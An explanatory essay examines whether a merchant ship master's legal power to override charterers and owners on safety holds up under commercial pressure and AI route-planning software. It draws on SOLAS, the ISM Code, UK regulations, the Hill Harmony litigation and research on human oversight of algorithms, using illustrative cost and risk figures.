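# Whether a Ship Master's Legal Power to Refuse Survives Commercial Pressure and AI Scheduling Tools

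## Who decides on a merchant ship

The master of a merchant ship is its captain, who has legal command of the vessel and everyone working aboard. International rules give the master overriding authority to set aside anyone else's instruction when safety or the prevention of pollution requires it. The master is also an employee. One company owns the ship, another may manage it, a third has often hired it, and each cares when it arrives. Increasingly, what these companies want reaches the ship through software that calculates a route, speed and arrival time. The master still has the legal right to refuse, but it is much less clear whether a master can use that right under commercial pressure and with software recommending what to do.

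A ship is carrying grain across the North Pacific in January. The charterer, the company that has hired the ship, uses a routing program that compares several tracks against the weather forecast. The program recommends a northern track, which runs close under a deep low and gets the ship in a day sooner than a southern one. An operator at the charterer emails the master the waypoints and asks him or her to follow them. After considering the forecast swell and how the ship rolls with this cargo, the master would rather go south. The law lets the master do that and forbids the charterer to interfere. But the master also knows that the terminal has already allotted a berth, that someone will ask about the lost day, and that the program can calculate its cost within seconds.

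### Who pays for the day

Many shipowners hire a manager, a separate firm that finds the crew, maintains the ship and looks after its safety procedures. The shore office is the staff ashore who deal with the master from day to day, whether they work for the owner or the manager. These staff do not all want the same thing. The Nautical Institute's *Time pressures in the maritime industry*, a guide for owners and managers from a professional body for mariners, describes companies where the commercial department takes on the voyages while the technical department is responsible for the ship's safety. The two departments are sometimes separate legal entities, and the commercial staff may earn bonuses for keeping the ship in use.

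The charterer's interests depend on the contract. Under a time charter, the charterer hires the ship with its crew for a period and pays a daily rate, called hire. The charterer also pays for fuel, while the owner pays for crew wages, repairs and insurance. Under a voyage charter, the charterer pays freight, a price for carrying a particular cargo from one port to another, and the owner pays the costs of the voyage, including fuel. Under a bareboat charter, the charterer takes the ship without a crew and runs it much as an owner would.

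Suppose hire is $36,000 a day and the ship burns $18,000 worth of fuel a day at 14 knots. If the southern track adds a day, a time charterer pays an extra $54,000 in hire and fuel. The owner still collects hire and loses nothing, at least until the charterer tries to recover the money, and such disputes do end up in court. On a voyage charter the freight is the same whichever way the ship goes, so the owner pays the extra $18,000 for fuel and loses a day the ship could have spent earning on its next job. The master therefore tends to hear about the short route from a customer when the ship is on time charter, and from the master's own employer when it is on voyage charter.

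The best speed for a charterer depends on fuel as well as time, so The Nautical Institute simplifies a little when it says that, under either contract, the charterer aims to carry as much cargo as possible in the shortest time. A ship's daily fuel consumption rises very roughly with the cube of its speed. If *H* is the daily hire and *kv*³ the daily fuel bill at speed *v*, the cost of each mile is proportional to (*H* + *kv*³)/*v*. This is lowest where *kv*³ = *H*/2, when a day's fuel costs half a day's hire. With the figures above, the cheapest speed is 14 knots. If the hire halves to $18,000, it drops to about 11. So a time charterer wants speed most when ships are expensive to hire, or when arriving late would lose a berth or a sale. An owner on a voyage charter can do the same calculation, replacing *H* with the ship's likely daily earnings on its next job.

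Owners have their own reasons to hurry. A ship earns money only while it is hired, so owners lose money on idle days between contracts. The guide also mentions owners who press for early arrival so they can collect demurrage, the compensation a charterer owes when loading or unloading overruns the agreed time.

### Two rules, and whom they bind

The master's right rests on two texts from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. The first is the *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1974* (1974), known as SOLAS. The second, *Resolution MSC.153(78)* (2004), added regulation V/34-1, "Master's discretion", to SOLAS's fifth chapter, which covers navigation. The regulation came into force on 1 July 2006. Under it, the owner, the charterer, the company operating the ship and "any other person" may not "prevent or restrict" the master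 in any decision that, in the master's professional judgment, is necessary for the safety of life at sea and the protection of the marine environment.

The regulation's test depends on the master's own professional judgement, so a charterer cannot escape it merely by showing that another captain would have gone north. The regulation protects carrying out a decision as well as taking it. It covers decisions to protect life and the marine environment, but not the cargo, the schedule or the ship as property. The maritime lawyer Erik Kravets (2019), in *Who's Really in Charge of the Ship?*, describes the regulation as letting a captain make any call needed to protect people aboard "or to safeguard the vessel", which is broader than the wording. The difference rarely matters in heavy weather, because a sea that can break the ship can also kill the crew. It would matter if a master slowed down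 only to keep spray off a deck cargo.

The second text is IMO's *International Safety Management (ISM) Code*, mandatory under SOLAS since 1998. It requires each shipping company to run a safety management system, a documented set of procedures covering ship and shore. Under paragraph 5.2, the company must include in the system a clear statement emphasising the master's authority, and establish that the master has "the overriding authority and the responsibility" to make decisions on safety and pollution prevention and to ask the company for help.

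"Company" here means the owner, or a manager or bareboat charterer that has taken over the operation of the ship. It does not include time or voyage charterers. In the Pacific example, paragraph 5.2 therefore requires the owner's side, but not the charterer whose operator sent the waypoints, to recognise the master's authority. Only V/34-1 applies to that operator.

The two rules also work differently. V/34-1 is a prohibition that is broken only when somebody interferes with the master. Paragraph 5.2 is largely a requirement about what the company writes down. The company and each ship need certificates to operate, so auditors check the system. An auditor can easily find the required statement, but it is harder to find out whether a master could rely on it under pressure from a charterer.

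A master who has the last word also shares the blame for what follows, including the results of a recommendation the master could have rejected but did not. The Nautical Institute notes that people on the chartering side generally take overriding authority to mean that the master has ultimate control over safety. It warns them not to treat this as permission to apply heavy commercial pressure. In its view, an owner who passes on an unreasonable schedule and relies on the master to object has already failed in a duty of its own.

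IMO's code requires every company to appoint a designated person ashore, who has direct access to the highest level of management, monitors the safety of each ship and makes sure it gets enough support from land. How much this helps the master depends on who holds the job. The Nautical Institute describes designated persons who are also operations managers, expected both to speak up for the ship's safety and to make the ship perform for the charterer.

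IMO's *Study on the effectiveness and effective implementation of the International Safety Management (ISM) Code* (2024) reports that seafarers and others in the industry saw the master's authority as "a grey area" with little or no protection in practice. It recommends strengthening the Code's section on the master and letting masters report breaches directly to the flag State (the country where the ship is registered) or to the country whose port the ship is in. It also records a complaint that the Code concentrates on the managing company and so lets the shipowner avoid responsibility. The study presents the views of a panel of four experts commissioned by IMO's secretariat, and IMO has not adopted them as its own.

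### How a state turns the rule into law

SOLAS binds the governments that join it. They promise to pass whatever laws are needed to give it full effect, and it applies to ships flying their flags. A charterer's operator in Geneva is not a party to the treaty, so if that operator bullies a master, any punishment has to come from some country's own law.

In Britain, for example, the *Merchant Shipping (Master's Discretion) Regulations 1997* implemented an earlier SOLAS rule on the master's discretion, which a conference of member governments had adopted in November 1995. Regulation 3 barred the owner, charterer, manager or anyone else from preventing or restricting a decision that the master judged necessary for safe navigation. Doing so "without reasonable excuse" was a crime. The penalty on summary conviction, the procedure for less serious cases, was a fine up to a statutory maximum. On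 indictment it was up to two years in prison, a fine, or both.

The Regulations applied to British ships anywhere in the world and to foreign ships in British waters. They did not change the powers of pilots or harbour masters. Unlike V/34-1 today, they covered only safe navigation and did not mention the marine environment, so they would not have protected a master who refused an order to pump oily water over the side.

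The UK government revoked the 1997 Regulations in 2002. The current law is the *Merchant Shipping (Safety of Navigation) Regulations 2020*, which apply V/34-1 directly and automatically bring any later amendment of it into British law. The maximum penalty is still two years. The offence no longer includes the words about a reasonable excuse, and the offender is now "the person responsible", who could be hard to identify when an owner, a manager, a charterer and a routing company are all sending messages to the ship.

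That may soon change. In September 2026 the UK government consulted on replacing the 2020 Regulations. Its *Consultation Document* (2026) proposes to extend liability for breaches of the master's discretion to the company. The draft *Merchant Shipping (Safety of Navigation) Regulations 2027* go further and list the owner, the charterer and the company alongside anyone else responsible, with the same maximum sentence. The government hopes to bring them into force during 2027. The consultation also asks how far the remote operator of an autonomous ship might take over duties under such laws. Its examples include reporting and routeing but not the master's discretion.

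Even a well-drafted offence covers only fairly crude interference. An order to hold course under threat of dismissal looks like a restriction, but an email asking the master to think again probably does not. If the manager does not offer that master another contract three months later, it would be hard to prove that the southern track was the reason, and the wording leaves it uncertain whether this would count as restricting the decision.

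Yet masters do worry about that kind of consequence. The shipowners' liability insurers, in the International Group of P&I Clubs' *Using the Master's Overriding Authority*, acknowledge that some masters may hold back for fear of repercussions, and they urge managers to promise support in advance. Kravets mentions fears of job loss, a reprimand or a missed promotion. He advises masters to assume that any use of the authority will come under attack, possibly in court, and to collect photographs, witnesses and log entries. The advice is sensible, but it makes refusing the recommended route much more work than following it, and the master may already be short of sleep.

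### Pressure without an order

Much of the pressure on a master never comes as an order. The Nautical Institute divides time pressure into three kinds by how it reaches the person who feels it.

Explicit pressure is a formal instruction with a deadline, from someone who appears entitled to give it. For example, the shore office might tell a ship to have its hold ready for the next cargo in less time than it takes to do the job properly. Such instructions sometimes leave a record that an auditor or accident investigator can find later.

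Pressure is implicit when nobody mentions a time. For example, the technical department asks a ship to carry out a repair without giving a deadline. Such requests nearly always go to the top of the list on this ship, so the crew put this one there too. The guide sums up their thinking as "This is what they really want". Investigations will seldom find this kind of pressure.

Self-induced pressure comes from a person's own sense of what the job demands. For example, a master accepts an unreasonable task without objecting and hopes to manage it by cutting corners. The guide suggests that this happens mostly on ships, because the crew carry out the work.

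The line between implicit and self-induced pressure is blurry, and the guide attributes some self-induced pressure to company culture. A master who has seen colleagues get into trouble for arriving late may feel pressure without a hint from anyone. Implicit pressure can also become explicit as it passes from master to officers, if the master senses what the company wants and gives it as a plain order. The guide is practitioners' advice and does not measure how often any of this happens, but its distinction is useful because V/34-1 fits explicit pressure best and the other two kinds badly.

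The same difficulty appears in how people ashore direct a ship. The master can refuse an order, log the refusal and, if need be, cite the regulation. A target, such as an arrival time or a fuel allowance, is a figure against which someone will later judge the voyage. The master is still free to choose on the day, but a bad choice has consequences. The Nautical Institute is wary of companies that tighten targets every year without considering the risks, and warier still when pay depends on the result. One of its examples is a charterer who pays the crew directly for cleaning tanks, and pays so much that the job takes priority over everything else.

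A schedule often works as a default, a choice that takes effect without an instruction unless someone acts to change it. Suppose that in the Pacific example the operator never sends an email. The northern track is already in the voyage plan when the master opens it, the engine setting matches the planned speed, and the terminal has allotted a berth based on the program's arrival time. Nobody has told the master to do anything, so there may be nothing to refuse. To go south, the master has to alter the plan, report a later arrival and explain why without being asked. Paragraph 5.2 still gives the master the authority to do all that, and V/34-1 would still forbid anyone to block it, but neither rule requires anyone to ask the master before the ship turns north.

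## How a veto can lose its force in theory

Even a master who is consulted may have no better route to suggest than the program's. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) analyses this problem for organisations in general, separating formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A boss with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate, but has little reason to if the subordinate knows far more and the two want roughly the same thing.

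### The uninformed decision-maker

The model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who makes recommendations. On questions of safety at sea, the master is the principal, despite being an employee, and the charterer's routing desk with its software is the agent. There are several possible projects, here routes, which look alike until someone studies them. At least one is so bad that choosing none is better than choosing blindly. By putting in effort, the master has probability *E* of learning what every route is worth, and the agent has probability *e*.

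An informed master takes the best route, whatever the adviser prefers. If only the adviser is informed, the master does best to approve the adviser's preferred route, because it is probably decent and a blind guess could be disastrous. The adviser therefore in effect decides with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, the chance that the adviser is informed and the master is not.

Suppose *E* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.9. The master really decides on 20% of occasions and the adviser on 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. On the other 8% neither knows anything, and in the model nothing happens, though a real ship would continue on its planned track. If more time and better weather data raise *E* to 0.6, the adviser's share falls to 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%, although the master's legal position is unchanged.

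In the model, the master also has a reason to keep *E* low. Let *B* be what the best route is worth to the master, and α the fraction of *B* that the master gets on average from the adviser's favourite. Before subtracting the cost of effort, the master can expect *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*, so each percentage point added to *E* is worth (1 − α*e*)% of *B*. With α = 0.8, that is 0.6% of *B* when *e* is 0.5, but only 0.28% when *e* is 0.9. So even if nobody puts pressure on the master, a better-informed adviser reduces what the master gains by studying the weather, and the adviser decides more often.

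Overload and urgency have a similar effect. A principal with too many things to study learns less about each. When delay costs money, the principal in the model approves the proposal after a shorter investigation, or without any investigation if α is high enough.

A veto can still be of some use to a principal who doesn't know what the options are worth. Aghion and Tirole note that if one option is worse than doing nothing, and the agent can prove what each option is worth, the principal can withhold approval until the agent shows that the proposal is not the bad option. A master in port could refuse to sail until the operator sends the forecast wave heights along the northern track. This is harder in mid-ocean, where the ship must take some route.

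Software fits the adviser's role imperfectly. In the model, the agent's advice may be slanted because he gets a private benefit from his favourite project. A routing program has no interests of its own, but the person or company that chose what it minimises and how large a wave it tolerates has some. So α measures how far the master's aims overlap with theirs. The overlap changes with the weather, because the cheapest route is usually safe enough for everybody on a calm sea but may not be in a storm.

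Aghion and Tirole's main argument for giving up control is weaker here too. They consider some loss of control worthwhile because a human agent who expects the boss to overrule him puts less work into his proposals. This concern doesn't apply to a program, which calculates its route just as thoroughly even if the master ignores it.

### What refusing costs the master

In the basic model, the principal loses nothing by overruling the agent. Aghion and Tirole also consider what they call contingent delegation, where the agent acts without asking and the principal can reverse the decision only at some loss. An informed principal then accepts small losses from the agent's decision and intervenes only when they exceed the loss from reversing it. A master whose voyage plan already follows the northern track is in much the same position, except that the master personally bears much of the loss from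 changing the plan.

A simple rule with made-up figures illustrates why this matters. It puts a price on people's lives so that the two sides can be compared. Let *p* be the extra chance of a serious accident on the northern track, *L* the master's personal loss if it happens, and *c* the master's personal cost of refusing. The master refuses if *pL* is greater than *c*, that is, if *p* is greater than *c*/*L*.

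Suppose a ship carries twenty people, including the master. An accident would cost each of them $5 million, and a refusal would add a day at sea, which costs each of them $500 in inconvenience. If refusing costs the master nothing else, the master would refuse when the risk of an accident exceeds 500/5,000,000, or 1 in 10,000. The other nineteen would choose the same threshold. Now suppose that refusing also gives the master a 10% chance of losing the next contract, worth $100,000. This adds $10,000 to the master's expected cost and raises the master's threshold to about 1 in 480.

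| Whose costs and losses count | Cost of going south | Loss in an accident | Refuse if the extra risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The master, with no repercussions | $500 | $5 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| The master, with the next contract at stake | $10,500 | $5 million | about 1 in 480 |
| Everyone aboard, counting the master's contract | $20,000 | $100 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| Everyone aboard and the charterer | $74,000 | $100 million | about 1 in 1,350 |

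If the extra risk is 1 in 1,000, everyone aboard would be better off going south, but a master who followed the rule would take them north. That remains true if the threat to the master's contract counts as a cost to the whole ship's company. The people aboard don't pay for the detour, so the last row adds the $54,000 of hire and fuel from the Pacific example. It leaves out the value of the ship and cargo; including them would lower the threshold again. Even with the hire and fuel added, the worried master accepts almost three times as much risk as would be best for everyone counted in that row.

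Blame for an accident has the opposite effect. A master who expects to lose a licence or go to prison after an accident has a larger *L* and refuses at a lower risk. If *L* is $7 million and nobody punishes refusals, the threshold falls to 1 in 14,000. The charterer could then fairly complain that the master spends other people's money to avoid tiny risks, so removing every consequence of refusal also has a drawback. An accident could also happen on the southern track, and the master would then have to defend a decision made against the program's advice, which is another reason to follow that advice.

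### The accident nobody sees

Experience may not correct a bad threshold, because the evidence is one-sided. The ship's log, the fuel figures and the hire account all show the extra day a detour took, but no record shows whether the detour prevented an accident.

Suppose 1,000 ships meet a storm like the one in the Pacific example, and the northern track adds a 1 in 1,000 risk of a serious accident. If every master goes south, charterers' accounts show $54 million in extra costs. On average, the detours prevent one accident, but nobody can tell which ship avoided it, and the other 999 detours look unnecessary afterwards. The detours were still worth making on the figures above, where an accident costs the people aboard $100 million.

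A master who always goes north gets misleading feedback too. After 100 such choices, about 90% of these masters (0.999¹⁰⁰) would retire with no accidents and a reputation for arriving on time.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, expect something similar wherever people rely on AI. Trust grows with every satisfactory use, and severe failures may be too rare to bring it back down to the level the system deserves. They call the gap between actual and deserved trust "calibration debt". The paper is a perspective piece that proposes this mechanism without measuring it, but routing software seems a good candidate. Every safe arrival by the northern track counts in the program's favour, although it is weak evidence about a danger that appears once in a thousand voyages. It would be fairer to judge a refusal by what the master could have known from the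 forecast that day, but checking the fuel bill is easier.

### Could the master pass as an effective overseer?

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions under which a person supervising an AI system can reduce its risks: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference. A master has plenty of it, since the ship turns when the master orders it to. Sterz and colleagues distinguish real but unattractive options from "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. Going south may be very unattractive, but it is a real option, so on this definition a threat to the master's career leaves causal power intact. Delay is more dangerous, because once the ship is deep inside the storm, there may be no safe track left to choose.

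Epistemic access, which is close to the model's *E*, means knowing enough about the situation, including which actions would reduce the risk. The master knows the ship and can see the waves, but may not know what the program minimises, what wave limit someone entered or how old the forecast is. Seeing the program's recommendation first may also bias the master's judgement, because people tend to notice whatever agrees with an answer they have already seen. Sketching a route before opening the program's would help reduce that bias.

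A person with self-control can choose any available action and carry it through. Severe lack of sleep is one of the paper's examples of how people lose self-control, and masters are often tired after a port call or a night of bad weather.

Someone with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risks while giving other interests their due. Sterz and colleagues worry that conflicting roles can undermine such intentions. They give the example of a personnel manager who has to guard against unfair hiring recommendations and also hire the strongest candidates. A ship's master likewise has to deliver the cargo on time while guarding against unsafe routes. They add that people who must file a report after every override may stop overriding if they think they have no good explanation to offer. A master who has to account for a lost day is in a similar position.

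Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) think that research has neglected this question of motivation, as they write in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. In their workshops, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of two exercises, each with 41 student answers. They often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Supervising a routing program over a long, calm crossing could be similarly frustrating.

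The master clearly has causal power, but whether the other three conditions are met depends on the ship, the company and the events of the night. A master with the 1 in 480 threshold might meet all four. This person can turn the ship, understands the danger, is wide awake and sincerely wants everybody to get home, but also has a family to support. Whether this master's intentions are fitting depends on how much weight people may give to their own livelihoods. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "fitting" vague so that the standard can vary with the job.

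### Who gets the blame, and who gets the cover

On the same account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for what happens, so an exhausted master with no idea how the program works is not fully to blame for accepting a bad route. Other people may blame the master anyway. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" protects the technology, because the nearest human takes the blame for something he or she only partly controlled.

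One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generator, and managers had kept the plant running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this plane.

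US rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the "final authority" on its operation. IMO's code similarly gives the master both overriding authority and responsibility. Elish argues that automation has spread control among designers, managers and regulators, while responsibility has stayed with the pilot.

The two accidents illustrate the idea well, but they cannot show how common the pattern is, and Elish is writing about public perceptions rather than legal liability. The article also describes a case in which the manufacturer was blamed rather than the operators. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. By the time the press reported it, months of inquiries had traced the fault to software. The technicians could not have seen that anything was wrong. A master who could see the swell would find it harder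 to escape blame.

Operators may not see their own responsibility the way others see it. In a drone-oversight experiment, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a crash than participants with a meaningful choice.

In the refusal rule, the prospect of blame raises *L* and should make the master quicker to refuse. The effect ashore is more worrying, because whoever sets the program's wave limit has less reason to set it carefully if the master takes the blame for a bad route.

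Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, finds a similar problem in government. He examined 41 policies, including laws and guidance documents, that call for a human to oversee public-sector algorithms. The policies assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, but Green argues from studies of people overriding algorithms that they mostly can't. The requirement then does harm by reassuring everyone that a flawed tool is safe and by moving accountability from the leaders and vendors who chose the tool to the staff who have to work with it.

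The 2016 case *State v. Loomis* shows how this can happen. Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as they kept their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that a score is pointless if it may never change a sentence, and that it can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. If the court did not trust the program on its own, it had little evidence that adding a judge would solve the problem. He wants agencies to publish a written case for each tool, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win public approval before using it.

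In shipping, Green's objection implies that a routing program needs better safety limits if it relies on masters to reject its dangerous routes. The objection only partly carries over, because the master's authority is much older than routing software and nobody invented it to make the software acceptable. It does apply if a charterer or software company cites the master's final say as a reason not to improve the program.

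By 2026 there were names for this sort of arrangement. Kasneci and Kasneci call it "fictional human oversight" when a reviewer is formally in charge but in practice cannot exercise independent judgment, for instance because there is too little time or evidence. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) focus more on language, comparing the phrase "human in the loop" to the green labels that companies put on polluting products. They tell readers to ask what effect the human has on decisions and what evidence shows it. If the human has no evident effect, they suspect humanwashing.

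### Deterrence or disuse

That test is hard to pass for a veto that works without being used. An operator who knows that a master will refuse to pass close under a deep low has no reason to propose it, so the veto keeps the ship out of danger without leaving a refusal to count. Aghion and Tirole argue that anyone who measures a boss's real authority by how often the boss overrules subordinates must allow for the proposals that subordinates never made because they knew they would be overruled. They also distinguish rubber-stamping from deliberate restraint, in which a well-informed boss lets small things go to build a reputation for stepping in only when it matters.

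Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, reach a similar view by a different argument. They distinguish a human who acts as a gate, without whom no decision is made, from one who acts as a switch and can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. A master who must sign the voyage plan is a gate, while one who receives a plan that takes effect automatically is a switch. In their view, a person acting as a switch who never intervenes still provides oversight if they were watching and would have stopped a bad result, but a gate who signs everything provides no real oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and an unused veto could meet that standard.

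The threat of a veto can deter an operator from proposing a dangerous route, but only if the operator expects the master to refuse it. It therefore deters only routes that are riskier than the master will accept. An operator who knows that the master will tolerate a risk of 1 in 480 can go on proposing routes with a risk of 1 in 1,000. If software proposes the routes, the threat has no effect unless someone notices which routes masters reject and changes the program's limits accordingly.

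A low number of refusals could therefore reflect either deterrence or disuse, and override rates alone can't show which. Kasneci and Kasneci make the same observation about reviewers who approve nearly everything, since the model may be very good or the review may be a formality. They suggest indicators such as the time reviewers spend on each case and how often they catch planted errors. Planting a dangerous route at sea would be reckless, but a company could plant one in a simulator, where masters who still had a working veto would reject it.

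Studying real voyages would also help, because a simulator can't reproduce the fear of losing a contract. Before seeing the program's route, masters could record the one they would choose. If the veto deters bad proposals, the program's route should usually be one that the master considers safe. If masters often record a safer route and then sail the program's, they have stopped using their veto. Surveys of masters' fears are also relevant, though they can't show what an operator would have proposed to a master more willing to refuse.

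Evidence from the charterer's side would be at least as useful. If the veto deters charterers, there should be signs of it, such as withdrawn requests, wave limits tightened after a refusal, or more cautious routes for masters known to refuse. A company could also guarantee the next contract to any master who refuses a route on safety grounds. A sudden rise in well-founded refusals would then suggest that masters had been keeping their objections to themselves. Comparing contract renewals for masters who refused with those for similar masters who didn't would replace the invented figure for career harm in the illustration above with a measured one.

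## Court rulings on masters who refused charterers' routes

When a master refuses a charterer's route, the dispute over who pays for the extra days sometimes reaches a court. The leading English case concerns the *Hill Harmony*, a bulk carrier whose master twice refused to cross the North Pacific by the route the charterers had ordered. The claim was for less than $90,000, but it took nearly seven years and four decisions to resolve, and the winner changed twice.

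### Two crossings from Vancouver

In 1994 Whistler International had the *Hill Harmony* on time charter and hired it out to Kawasaki Kisen Kaisha, which for a while hired it out again to Tokai. Whistler was therefore in the owner's position in its dispute with Kawasaki. The contracts used the New York Produce Exchange (NYPE) form, a standard time charter.

The two voyages, which began in January and April, were from Vancouver to Japan. Each time the charterers, on the advice of the weather routing firm Ocean Routes, ordered the master to follow the great circle, the shortest route over the globe, which curves far to the north between Vancouver and Japan. The master instead took a southern route that the lawyers called the rhumb line, which is a course on a constant compass bearing. According to *Rhumb Line or Great Circle?*, a note in a maritime law journal, this added about 1,200 miles and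 7.7 days to the first voyage, and 900 miles and four days to the second. A true rhumb line from Vancouver to Tokyo Bay is only about 300 miles longer than the great circle, so the master probably sailed well south of the rhumb line too.

He refused because he had met heavy weather on the northern route during a voyage the previous October. It is unclear how bad the weather was. *Time Charter* (2000), published by Steamship Mutual, a liability insurer for shipowners, mentions typhoons and substantial damage. But the arbitrators who first heard the dispute had no oral evidence, and the master's "somewhat sketchy" statement did not specify the damage.

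The charterers deducted the extra hire and fuel from what they owed. *The Hill Harmony*, a later note in the same journal, gives the total as almost $90,000, or less than $8,000 for each day lost.

### Employment or navigation

Clause 8 of the NYPE form requires the master to make his voyages "with the utmost despatch", meaning without avoidable delay, and to follow the charterers' orders "as regards employment", meaning the commercial use of the ship. The owner remains responsible for navigation. The contracts also incorporated the Hague-Visby Rules, an international code for carrying goods by sea. These rules excuse the carrier for losses caused by the master's "act, neglect, or default" in navigating or managing the ship.

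Much therefore depended on whether the choice of route was a matter of navigation or employment. If it was navigation, the charterers had no right to give the order, and Whistler had a defence to the delay complaint even if the master had misjudged the weather. If it was employment, Whistler would lose unless the master had a good reason to refuse.

A majority of the arbitrators found for the charterers. They thought the master had to obey unless he could justify refusing, and that one bad voyage some months earlier was not enough. They also rejected the navigation defence, because the master had chosen the southern route before sailing and had not altered course at sea.

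In the High Court, Mr Justice Clarke reversed the award. He reasoned that an order to go to port A was employment, but an order about how to get there was navigation, as was an order to pass on one side of an island rather than the other. The UK P&I Club's *Hill Harmony* points out that, on this view, the master could choose any route, justified or not. The Court of Appeal agreed with the result but paid more attention to the master's motives. He had chosen his course in good faith to keep the ship out of danger, and the court treated such a choice as navigation whether he made it at sea or in port.

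The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, restored the arbitrators' award in December 2000. Lord Bingham held that charterers may choose both the ports and the route between them, subject to safety and the terms of the contract. Lord Hobhouse treated the choice of ocean route as part of the ship's employment, "her scheduling, her trading so as to exploit her earning capacity". A time charterer pays for the ship by the day, so the choice of route largely determines the cost of the voyage.

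Lord Hobhouse also thought the classification made no practical difference, because the northern route was the shortest and the promise of utmost despatch already required the master to take it unless he had a reason not to. The navigation defence did not protect Whistler either, since it did not cover a choice not to do what the contract required.

The maritime lawyers Lord, Box and Lawson, in *Negligence, Incompetence, Deviation and Unseaworthiness*, call the split between employment and navigation a "false dichotomy". They would accept that a decision can be both, and then ask which kinds of navigation the charterer controls. They also doubt Lord Hobhouse's remark that the master's error had nothing to do with seamanship. The master went south because he was afraid of the weather, and they think it makes no difference that his fear was ill founded. If his choice had counted as navigation,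 Whistler could have relied on the defence even though the master was wrong.

Other cases do little to clarify what counts as navigation. In 1915 a master put into Corunna in northern Spain and stayed for 23 days, partly because he was reluctant to face the Bay of Biscay in winter. The court held that this was not an error of navigation. Yet in *The Ocean Victory*, reported in 2014, the High Court said that deciding when to leave port in the prevailing wind, tide and weather is plainly a matter of navigation. The Court of Appeal later reversed that judgment without discussing this point. The courts seem to distinguish between handling present weather and declining a voyage because of possible weather, but a master acting on a five-day forecast does some of both.

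### What 360 other ships had done

The evidence in the case included a traffic count showing that 360 vessels had taken the northern route over three months. The extracts in Steamship Mutual's *Time Charter* (2001) show that this evidence was secondary. The Court of Appeal had been willing to accept an indirect route if it was usual and reasonable. Lord Hobhouse replied that the contract required utmost despatch, and that even if custom mattered, the northern route was the customary one. There was no evidence that any other route was usual.

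The 360 voyages are ample evidence of what ships normally do, but much weaker evidence that the route was safe for this ship in a particular week in January. The count combines large and small ships and calm and stormy weeks, and it leaves out any ship whose master looked at the forecast and went south.

A sample of 360 ships is also too small to reveal a rare danger. At the 1 in 1,000 risk used earlier, there is about a 70% chance that all 360 would cross without a serious accident. At a risk of 1 in 120, the chance is still about 5%.

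Still, the count makes a refusal harder to defend. The contract starts from the shortest route, and other ships' use of that route makes it look ordinary. A master who departs from it has to explain what was different about his ship or the conditions that week, and the master of the *Hill Harmony* could only point to an earlier voyage. A forecast of a particular storm or a surveyor's report of damage remaining from October would have strengthened his case. Ship-tracking data has since made such counts much easier to produce, so masters can expect to face this argument more often.

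### Reasons that count

Lord Hobhouse did not accept a mere preference for calm water as a reason to refuse a route, because ships are built to sail safely in heavy weather. But he left the master responsible for the safety of the ship, crew and cargo. The master may refuse an order that exposes the ship to "a risk which the owners have not agreed to bear", and in extreme situations must refuse it. An older judgment, quoted in the "Employment Clause" chapter of the textbook *Time Charters*, sounds stricter. In 1929, Mr Justice Roche expected captains to follow instructions "without undue question", short of "obviously grave danger".

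The test in these rulings differs somewhat from SOLAS regulation V/34-1, which protects whatever the master judges necessary for safety. In *Whistler International Ltd v Kawasaki Kisen Kaisha Ltd (The Hill Harmony)*, the master's own view of the danger was not enough, and he needed a justification that the arbitrators would accept. Both rules can apply at once, because one forbids interference with the master and the other decides who bears the cost. A charterer could be forbidden to stop a master from turning south and still be entitled to deduct the extra days from the hire. This weakens the protection considerably for a master who worries about what the company will think of the bill.

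American arbitrators have sometimes given masters more freedom to choose their route. Time Charters' *Conduct of Officers; Supercargo; Sailing Directions; Log; Ventilation of Cargo* describes *The Andros Mentor*, a 1985 New York case in which a master bound from Vancouver to the Philippines declined the charterer's routing advice and took a route 688 miles longer. A service hired by the owner had recommended the longer route, and the master believed from earlier crossings that it was safer and more economical. The panel thought a master generally had a duty to follow the charterer's sailing directions, but called the master "the sole judge" of the best and safest course. Another New York panel, in *Reefer Express Lines v Cool Carriers*, held that a master could not take a longer route against orders. According to the UK P&I Club, the facts in that case were less favourable to the charterers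 than in *The Hill Harmony*.

A master who doubts an order may question it before complying. West P&I's *Charterparty Considerations* (2026) cites *The Houda* for the master's right to delay an order for a reasonable time while assessing whether it is safe. Steamship Mutual gives a routing order that worries the master as an example of when delay is appropriate. The right is less useful in mid-ocean than in port, because a ship making 14 knots covers 336 nautical miles in a day.

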